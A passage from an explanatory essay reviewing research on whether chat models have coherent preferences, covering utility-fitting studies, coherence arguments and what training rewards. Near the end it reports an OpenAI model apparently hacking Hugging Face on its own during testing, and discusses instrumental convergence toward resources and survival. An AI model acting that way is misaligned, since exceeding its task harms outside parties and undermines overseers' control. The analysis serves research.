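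Preferring short explanations doesn't solve the problem, because three different explanations of the same policy are all close to the shortest possible. The first gives a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that follows the policy regardless. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The third gives a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that takes the lowest. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and each of these adds only a few instructions to a description of the policy itself.

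Every sensible explanation of a model's choices has an opposite of about the same length, with both the preferences and the way of choosing reversed. A model that always picks tea might like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and always choose the worst option available. More observation can't show which explanation is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Measuring length differently doesn't help much either, unless the measure is so contrived that flipping a sign takes a long program.

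They also argue, less convincingly, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are complicated and that scholars have long failed to find a simple theory of them. But human behavior is complicated too, so a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the upside-down twin of that explanation would be almost as short.

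Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about rationality that we can't learn from behavior. The claim that a chat model maximizes utility includes such an assumption. That assumption rules out the possibility that the model always chooses the worst option, but it also treats every mistake as a preference. If a model always gets a certain sum wrong, a utility function that fits its answers has to rank the wrong number above the right one.

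### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They take a utility function, work out how a more or less competent maximizer of it would behave, and measure how much better this predicts the actual behavior than random guessing does. For a single choice with $k$ options, the score is

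$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\big],$$

where $d$ is the option chosen and $\pi_\beta$ makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. The number $\beta$ represents competence. Their example is a mouse that goes left or right to find cheese. If it heads toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Random movement scores zero.

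The score depends on the domain, as the toy model's first token shows. Suppose prompts A and B are equally common, and the model picks tea 80 percent of the time after A and 30 percent after B. A utility function over drinks alone can only give tea its average probability of 55 percent, and scores 0.005. One that ranks the drink the user names first higher gives that drink its average probability of 75 percent, and scores 0.131. A utility function over prompt and drink together matches the probabilities exactly and scores 0.138. Nearly all of that score comes from the preference for the first-named drink, which takes only a few words to state.

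MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend on the policy's own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. They avoid this by measuring utility over other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score still doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

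They also tested the score on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more policies now succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the area. The same principle applies to power, since passing a test is weak evidence about a chooser if most random choosers also pass. However, the score stayed high when the method could search for any utility function over squares. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the one the experimenters had given it.

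### A regularity in histories that isn't a goal

A claim about a chat model can also be informative without restricting the domain to drinks or cheese. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) found a regularity in how models respond to entire histories. They built large tables with a row for each opening text and a column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens.

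A table has low rank if every row is a weighted mix of a small number of basic rows. A short list of numbers then captures everything about an opening that affects what the model will write later. Golowich and colleagues used up to about 10,000 openings and as many continuations, and found that several trained models have tables close to low rank. The importance of successive basic rows falls off as a power law, with an exponent slightly above one half for most models. When the exponent is above one half, a fixed number of basic rows approximates the table well however large it becomes. When it is below one half, the number needed grows in proportion to the table.

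The finding could have been false, because the design of these networks forces low rank for the next token but not for longer continuations. An untrained version of one model had an exponent of only about 0.37, and the pattern emerged early in training. The pattern also helps predict the model's behavior. Golowich and colleagues wrote one opening's row as a mix of other openings' rows, then used the same weights to combine the model's responses to those openings and generate 15 new tokens. The result was closer to the model's real behavior than an earlier checkpoint of the model was.

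Low rank is also a fact about utility over histories. A sampling model maximizes its own log-probabilities plus an entropy bonus, so low rank means that those utilities follow a pattern that an arbitrary policy's wouldn't. But low rank doesn't show that the model has a goal, because the weights can be negative. Suppose a model's scores for tea, water and coffee are 2, 0 and −2 after one prompt and −2, 0 and 2 after another. The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the table has the lowest rank possible, even though the model's ranking of the drinks has reversed. Low rank means that a model's behavior after one text helps predict its behavior after others, which could be true of a model that only imitates an encyclopedia.

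### Predicting new choices

The most direct test of a utility function is to fit it to some of a model's choices and use it to predict others. If 22 well-chosen answers reveal a ranking of ten drinks, the ranking predicts the answers to the remaining questions, and someone answering by coin toss would have almost no chance of matching every prediction. The test also guards against having too many parameters. Extra parameters improve the fit to old choices or leave it unchanged, but they improve predictions only if they capture something that carries over to new choices.

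A model's randomness limits how accurately anyone can predict its choices. If a model chooses tea 80 percent of the time, even someone who knows that probability can guess its answer correctly only 80 percent of the time. An accuracy of 75 percent might therefore be close to the limit for one model and far below it for another. Researchers can estimate the limit by asking the model the same question many times. Random guessing may also be too low a baseline, since a simple rule such as "pick the first option" may do much better.

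What a successful prediction means depends on which choices we hold out. If we hold out random pairs but keep the same wording and items, we test whether the model has a ranking under that wording. If we hold out a whole wording, we test whether the ranking carries over to it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this kind of change might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behavior only in the situations where we observed it.

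The toy model illustrates the difference. Suppose we see its choices only after prompt A, "Tea or coffee?", where it picks tea 80 percent of the time. Three utility functions fit equally well, and we use each to predict its choices after prompt B, "Coffee or tea?". The scores again measure how much better the predictions are than a coin toss:

| What the utility function rewards | Score on prompt A | Prediction for prompt B | Score on prompt B |
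|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.19 | Tea 80% of the time | −0.50 |
| The first drink named | 0.19 | Coffee 80% of the time | 0.05 |
| Particular histories | 0.19 | None | None |

The model picks coffee 70 percent of the time after prompt B. The preference for tea predicts this much worse than a coin flip, and the preference for the first drink does slightly better. The utility function over histories has no values for prompt B until we run the model on it and fill them in, so it can't be wrong about that prompt.

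## What have tests on chat models found?

Several research groups have fitted utility functions to chat models' choices and checked how well these functions predict other choices. They have reached different conclusions about whether the models have coherent preferences. To compare the results, we need to know what each utility function assigns numbers to and which answers would have counted against it.

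### Ranking 500 described outcomes

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of events. Some concern the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak", and others the wider world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they gave a model two descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 23 models and collected 20 answers per pair, ten with the descriptions in each order.

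They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which is a random-utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the mean utility of $x$ is one unit higher than that of $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ 84 percent of the time. By default, the procedure uses only about 9,000 of the 124,750 pairs of outcomes, selected step by step to be informative. The researchers left some pairs out of the fit and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted which option the model picked more often in those pairs.

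The predictions were right for 92.0 percent of these held-out pairs with GPT-4o and 50.3 percent with a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.76. Cycles also became rarer. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly drawn groups of three outcomes were circular, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices.

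This claim of coherence could have turned out false, because the preferences are over the 500 descriptions. A kayak has the same average utility and variance whether the alternative is a horse or $10, and whether the kayak is option A or option B. About 1,000 fitted numbers therefore have to account for thousands of choices and predict others. A chat model that chose at random, or whose preference for the kayak depended heavily on the alternative, would have failed the test. If the preferences had been over token histories instead, no answers could have conflicted.

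Mazeika and colleagues also tested for expected utility, which a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't guarantee. They fitted a utility to lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. In another test, each of 20 invented scenarios had two starting points and two endings. For instance, if Bob works hard, he has a 70 percent chance of promotion and a 30 percent chance of burning out. If the model values hard work only for where it leads, then

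$$U(\text{works hard}) = 0.7\,U(\text{promotion}) + 0.3\,U(\text{burnout}).$$

More capable models fit this pattern more closely. The fit was worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work lowering the chance of promotion, so not every set of numbers would fit the pattern.

These tests have several limitations. A list of utilities for 500 outcomes doesn't show how the model would rank an outcome that isn't on it, such as getting a slightly better kayak. A model could also score well by ranking outcomes by how desirable most people would find them, even if that ranking had no influence on what it does. Nobody carries out the model's choices after it answers. The descriptions also don't specify what is already true before the outcome occurs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might place little value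 on the news that it has been.

Some of the questions were open-ended, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. More capable models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so only 36.6 percent of the time. These answers also show only what a model says it would do, not what it does.

### Making an outcome gradually better

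If a model prefers a law protecting religious freedom over a new library, it should also prefer a stronger version of that law over the library. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each, three with less of whatever makes the outcome attractive and three with more. The original and its variants form a seven-step "ladder". After human reviewers revised some of the ladders, the researchers kept only the 100 whose order GPT-5.5 reliably recovered.

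The preference domain consists of these 700 descriptions and 30 fixed alternatives. The researchers compared every step of every ladder with every alternative, 20 times each. Each ladder and alternative therefore give a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

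A single fall counts against coherence. Here are the shares of curves that passed for the GPT-5.4 models, from smallest to largest, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle model did best in both columns. Pass rates didn't rise steadily with size across the other models either. Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0 percent of the time, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80.1 percent. GLM-4.5, an open model from China, did worse with reasoning, falling from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

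The models largely agreed that higher steps were better. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the higher one at least 99 percent of the time. If it also picks step 4 over the library and the library over step 5, its preferences form a cycle. Failure rates varied by topic. With reasoning on, 89 percent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39 percent about personal freedom.

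One objection to the strict measure is that it fails a curve for a small dip. If step 4 beats the library in all 20 trials and step 5 beats it in 19, the curve fails, though the model clearly prefers both to the library. Even if each of the six steps independently had a 92 percent chance of going the right way, only 61 percent of curves would pass. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study of transitivity, makes the related point that variable choices don't by themselves indicate irrational decision-making. Researchers need a standard for how lopsided choices must be before they attribute a preference to the model.

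Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection and added other measures. They fitted the closest curve without reversals to each set of win rates, and it accounted for 93 percent of the variation on average. They also fitted a statistical model that predicts choices from an outcome's position on its ladder. They compared its predictions for pairs of held-out trials, one that the ladder outcome won and one that it lost. The statistical model predicted a higher chance of winning for the first trial 91.8 percent of the time, which fell to 66.4 percent when they shuffled the steps. They conclude that the chat models respond to the steps but don't keep them in order.

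These measures show that the steps mean something to the models, but they don't settle the objection about dips. We would also expect a fit of 93 percent if most curves rose with a few small dips. But Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually near zero or one, which makes it more likely that many dips were complete reversals. Counting only the dips that cross 50 percent would distinguish cycles from minor fluctuations.

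The strict measure can also be too lenient. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in exactly half the trials at every step, because the order is balanced, so it passes on every curve. A model that ranks the library above every version of the law also passes, even though its choice never changes between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear trend, 58 percent. Reasoning also lowered that share for all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the model tracks how good an outcome is.

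### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies two tasks at a time and asked each model to name one on the first line and then do it, so the choice affected what the model did next. In one experiment, the options were questions like those people post on the question-and-answer site Quora. In another, they were tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments.

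The preferences are over tasks, and a cycle among them would count against coherence. Each model compared 720 pairs of work tasks and 900 pairs of questions from ten categories. The question pairs contain 2,400 groups of three questions. On the questions, cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general capability index (correlation −0.67).

Position bias complicates this result. Wang and colleagues randomized which option came first, but each pair normally came up only once, so the order wasn't balanced within a pair. A model that always picks the first option then produces the same pattern as a coin tosser, and a quarter of its groups of three are circular. To estimate preferences apart from position, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for whichever option came first. The table converts some of these estimates into the chance of picking the first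 of two equally attractive options:

| Model | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored whichever option was listed second when choosing between questions, but whichever was listed first when choosing between work tasks. Mistral Large's bias reversed even more sharply. Because position bias can change with the type of choice, we can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options more fully.

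The correction applies to the estimated preferences but not to the cycle counts, which use the raw choices. When Wang and colleagues dropped the six models with the strongest position biases on questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation was −0.43, which could be chance in a sample of 14 models. On work tasks, dropping the seven most biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which could also be chance. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias.

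Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered figures more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from a task's position in the prompt or from conflicting values. This is right if a task counts as the same option wherever it appears. But finding out whether a model has conflicting values requires separating the two causes.

Most models also strongly preferred questions resembling what they write when told to write anything they like, and avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, they were usually more likely to pick the short one if the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. These preferences concern the model's own activity, so we can't infer from them whether it cares what happens after it has finished.

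### Testing the axioms with gambles

A ranking of tasks or outcomes requires only completeness and transitivity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also tested continuity and independence, the two von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that concern gambles. The preference domain is the set of options in their invented decision problems. Some problems state a goal, and others leave the model to judge what is better. They measure each model's coherence by the share of its decisions that satisfy the axioms.

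Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues found that models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and they excluded such models from most of their later experiments. Emotional prompts lowered the scores modestly, and stronger ones lowered them more.

Tak and colleagues examined one reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, in more detail. When it chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount. Its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line, so it had little aversion to risk. These choices are coherent, but they may just reflect arithmetic. A model that calculates average payouts and picks the larger one will satisfy the axioms on such questions, however it would choose if the prizes were lives or laws. When the researchers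 prompted the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, so a utility function over sums of money alone can't describe its choices in both conditions.

Continuity is harder to test than some other axioms. Andrews notes that it places no constraint on choices among a finite set of options. If a model keeps a middling outcome rather than take a 99.9 percent chance of the best one and a 0.1 percent chance of the worst, it might still accept a 99.99 percent chance of the best. No finite number of refusals can show that the model would refuse every such gamble, so a test of continuity needs a further assumption about how small a risk should matter.

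*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines an index of completeness as the probability that the model picks one of the options on offer. Softmax sampling always leaves some chance that the model writes something else, so the index can't reach exactly one. Researchers therefore have to decide how close to one counts as complete.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

In real decisions, the probabilities usually don't come with the question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied four medical problems in which a model reads about a patient and either diagnoses a disease, rules it out or defers the decision. In a separate conversation, the model estimates the probability $p$ that the patient has the disease. The researchers then looked for three costs that would explain its decisions, one for a false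 alarm, one for a missed disease and one for deferring. The expected costs of the three actions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{\text{FN}}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}.$$

The preference domain includes only pairs of a decision and the patient's true condition, not the rest of the case notes, so the claim can fail. Suppose a model diagnoses the disease when it estimates a 30 percent probability but defers when it estimates 60 percent. The first decision makes sense only if deferring is at least 0.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second only if it is at most 0.4 times as bad. Both conditions can't hold if a false alarm is bad at all.

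The best-fitting costs correctly predicted 82 percent of decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 75 percent by GPT-5 with high reasoning, 73 percent by DeepSeek R1 and 61 percent by Llama 4 Scout. When Yamin and colleagues instead used the models' stated costs, they correctly predicted 24 to 60 percent.

These percentages are hard to interpret. In some conditions the models almost always deferred, and a near-zero cost of deferring fits that policy without showing any tradeoff between false alarms and missed disease. The test has low power in such cases because constant behavior is easy to rationalize. The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the question, the match rose to between 85 and 100 percent, but the models deferred less and the fitted cost of deferring went up. The tradeoff was therefore a weak preference,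 because it depended on how the question presented the same case.

The fitted costs still had some predictive use. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to apply and used the originally fitted costs to predict how much this would improve the models' decisions. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When they refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91, which suggests that the models had adopted the requested costs only imperfectly. The refitted costs explain the improvements only after the fact, since they were estimated from the same decisions that produced them.

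### Does a fitted ranking predict other behavior?

A utility function that predicts answers to "Which would you prefer?" might not predict anything else. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. Five models compared the entities in pairs and also ranked half of them directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher for each model. The models could also alphabetize the entities when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences.

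In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' recommendations closely matched their earlier preference rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they had ranked lower. These results support the claim that the preferences carry over to new requests, but the two requests are similar because both ask the model to judge which entity is better.

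The ranking was much worse at predicting performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and the other two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required many actions, preferences had no detectable effect.

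Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect on writing quality. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, reports that most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving elephants rather than cockroaches. Others were disturbing, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

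The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and another offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

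If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

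The judges could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to try hard, the resulting entries beat ordinary entries 76.8 percent of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries for preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary ones. So the models could improve when asked, but a preferred outcome didn't prompt them to.

Harmful causes did affect the results. When winning would fund one, the entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the result may reflect a learned response to harmful requests more than a general tendency to work for better outcomes.

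Other experiments have had mixed results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers, then uses them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where they no longer need to plan ahead. The most consistent difference between predicted and actual play was in the model's own monetary payoff. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist at a task leading to a donation depends on who will receive it. Deciding when to give up is more like choosing between options than writing a better sentence is, which may be why preferences affect it more.

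### How the results can all be true

The studies restrict the preference domain in different ways and look for different failures:

| Study | Preference domain | Possible refutation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | 500 described outcomes and lotteries | Unpredictable choices, frequent cycles | 92% of held-out choices predicted for GPT-4o |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 100 seven-step ladders and 30 alternatives | A better version wins less often | 25–80% of curves pass for chat models |
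| Wang and colleagues | Tasks the model must do | Cycles | Rarer in more capable models on questions; unclear on work tasks |
| Tak and colleagues | Options in invented decisions, including gambles | Axiom violations | Fewer violations with reasoning |
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnostic decisions and true conditions | Decisions that no fixed costs explain | 61–82% of decisions match |
| Slama and colleagues | 72 donation recipients | Ranking doesn't predict other behavior | Predicts advice, but not performance on long tasks |
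| Zhou and Ackerman | Outcomes funded if the model wins | Preferred outcomes don't improve the work | No reliable improvement |

One hypothetical model could produce several of these results. Suppose it has a fixed ranking of outcomes and uses it whenever someone asks which of two things is better, but writes every essay equally well unless the user tells it to try harder or the cause is harmful. Its ranking would predict its held-out choices and its donation advice, but not the quality of its essays. A utility function over outcomes would describe its answers to such comparisons, and Zhou and Ackerman's result would refute only the further claim that the model works toward those outcomes in everything it does.

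*Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* appear to conflict more directly, because they use similar outcomes and the same kind of question. But the ladders add a restriction, so a model that consistently ranked the stronger law below the weaker one would fail the ladder test despite having a utility function over descriptions. The models say they prefer the stronger law when they compare the two directly, so some of their failures are real inconsistencies. Even those needn't lower the earlier score much, because a utility function can predict more than nine pairs in ten while the remaining errors break up many seven-step curves.

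The disagreement about size is harder to explain. Mazeika and colleagues found a trend across 23 models with a wide range of ability, which allows for exceptions among closely related models like the three versions of GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B's result is more surprising, because it passed the ladder test about as often as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the output of larger ones. Flat curves, position bias or the strictness of the measure could also be responsible. To find out, researchers would need to run both tests on the same models with the same wording, and count full reversals separately from small dips.

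## Does training give chat models preferences over outcomes?

We can always describe a chat model as preferring to write exactly what it writes, but nobody expects training to produce a model that actually has this preference. Developers train models to solve equations, fix programs and satisfy users. A model with an arbitrary preference for certain sequences of tokens would do worse at these tasks than one that preferred outcomes such as a solved equation, so training should remove the arbitrary preference. If so, training gives us a reason to think that a model's preferences concern outcomes, which the coherence axioms don't. This is the strongest reply to the charge that coherence claims are vacuous, but it could be false, because it depends on what training rewards and what models learn from it.

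### Pressure on preferences that already exist

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) grants Shah's point that for any behavior, there is a utility function that fits it. She objects that he argues only about what coherence strictly implies, and that coherence could make some behavior more likely without ruling any out.

That objection isn't enough by itself. If every policy maximizes some utility function over histories, learning that a model does so shouldn't change any of our probabilities. But Grace also argues that coherence depends on whether an agent's behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on the behavior alone. An observer can invent a utility function for a creature that twitches on the ground, but the twitching may frustrate the creature's actual preferences, in which case the creature will change if it notices and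 is able to.

Her more realistic example is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. We could explain these choices by saying that the assistant enjoys agreeing to offers. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two things differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change how it decides.

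Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple agrees on where to go.

She describes three ways such pressure could act. An agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. A chat model's weights normally stay fixed while it talks to users, so it has little chance to reform itself from one conversation to the next. Most of the pressure has to come from developers, so it depends on what they want.

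Training can remove even a coherent taste. Suppose an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays. You have refused to pay $13 for one, and on Tuesday the AI buys you one for $15. The AI has been consistent, but together you could have bought the ball for $2 less, so you have a reason to change the AI. A developer likewise has a reason to change a model with a coherent taste for some odd sequence of tokens, if that taste leaves the developer at all worse off.

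Grace suspects that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, because it stops working against itself. For example, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort starting and canceling projects. She also thinks that becoming more coherent would rarely turn an agent into something like the twitching creature, since AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Her claim about what they start out caring about is an assumption that doesn't follow from coherence.

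She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still make the choices that Allais described. She also isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to become coherent. The argument doesn't obviously apply to a creature that has tendencies to behave in certain ways but nothing like preferences. AI Impacts similarly says that the pressure toward goals requires some minimal goal-directedness at the start, and we don't know whether chat models have it.

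### The 2026 exchange

In a 2026 comment on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky argued that training fills this gap. He gave the example of another money pump, in which someone with circular preferences swaps an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, paying a penny each time. He said that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will score such circular strategies poorly, and that evolution does the same to organisms. He granted that an AI could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but said training would eliminate it. He thought Shah's objection had missed this argument entirely.

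How far training removes circular trading depends on how the agent is graded. If the grade is the money left at the end, each circle costs three cents, and training favors agents that don't trade. If the grade is only whether the agent ends up with an apple, an agent that goes around once scores the same as one that never trades. A time limit or a charge for each step would make their scores differ. An agent needn't value circling infinitely to keep doing it. If it values a round trip at four cents, it will keep paying three, and training will discourage this only if the grade reflects the lost money.

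Byrnes answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that needs to be stated. The second is that if an agent cares about outcomes and is competent enough, it will show instrumental convergence, meaning it will seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival. High competence alone doesn't lead to instrumental convergence. A very competent agent that wanted to act at random from moment to moment, without planning, would satisfy that desire without gathering any resources.

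Byrnes strongly expects by default that powerful future AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes. He accepts training as a reason, since developers already reward models for results. He objects that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume this claim without argument. No theorem establishes it, and Byrnes thinks this leaves an important opening for anyone trying to build a powerful AI that also cares about other things.

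Yudkowsky has stated the premise separately elsewhere. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI. *The Problem* lists "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior" as one key point and the claim that ASI will pursue the wrong goals as another.

Yudkowsky also offered a real case as support, in which an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face on its own while OpenAI was testing it (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes attempts to explain the attack by instrumental convergence and suspects that the concept is too murky to have made any meaningful predictions. The attack does look more like the pursuit of a result than a preference for token sequences.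 But a single incident doesn't show whether the model had a lasting preference or was pursuing its current task.

### What counts as a coherence argument?

One commenter on Shah's post called its title false, though he accepted the narrower point about utility functions over histories. He thought "coherence arguments" usually refers to a broad family of arguments, including the one Yudkowsky had just made, and that many of them do entail goal-directed behavior. He said anyone who wants to exclude some of them should propose another name for the family.

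A defender of the title split Yudkowsky's comment into two claims. The first is a prediction that AI developers will keep using reinforcement learning on long tasks, which selects for agents that are good at steering toward outcomes. The second is that such agents will act like utility maximizers, with consistent preferences. The defender thought people had always used the term "coherence arguments" only for the second claim.

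The narrower usage seems better because the two halves need different evidence. A money pump argument is not evidence about what AI companies will reward next year. If one name covers both halves, readers can easily take the mathematical support for the second as support for the first.

Byrnes illustrated the gap with a classroom of teenagers who trade on a pretend stock market. They love making prices match funny numbers such as 69 and 666 and don't care about ending up with the most play money, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. The critic of the title replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade coherently. That would happen if other students did want the money and if losing it reduced a student's influence on prices. For a chat model, the closest thing to running out of money is a low score in training, so the reply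 applies only to habits that lower the score.

### What each stage of training scores

Developers usually begin with next-token pretraining, in which the model predicts existing text one token at a time. Its loss on each token, which training tries to reduce, is

$$-\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

This score doesn't depend on what happens as a result of the text. Suppose that in the training data, people answer "Tea or coffee?" with "tea" 80 percent of the time and "coffee" 20 percent. A model that predicts these frequencies has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives "tea" a probability of 99 percent has an average loss of 0.93, so training moves that probability back toward 80 percent. The model can't improve its score by steering the conversation, because the next token in the data is the same whatever the model predicts.

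Pretraining can still produce behavior that looks aimed at outcomes, because the people who wrote the text had aims. A model that learns to predict strong chess players' moves will tend to make winning moves. If the players in the data had been trying to lose, the same training would teach it to make losing moves.

In preference training, people or a trained reward model compare whole replies to the same prompt, and the resulting score depends on what a reply says and how it reads. A rater comparing two pieces of medical advice may want the patient to recover, but normally has only the text to judge by. If raters like confident advice, confident wording gets a higher score whether or not the advice helps the patient.

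Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes closest to what Yudkowsky describes. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and the reward depends on the final answer. Two solutions that take different routes to the same answer earn the same reward. Developers often add terms for length or format, and these depend on the text again:

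| Training signal | What the score depends on | Can two texts with the same final result score differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token pretraining | Each token of an existing text | Yes |
| Preference training | The whole reply | Yes |
| RLVR for correctness only | The final answer | No |
| RLVR with length or format terms | The final answer and features of the text | Yes |

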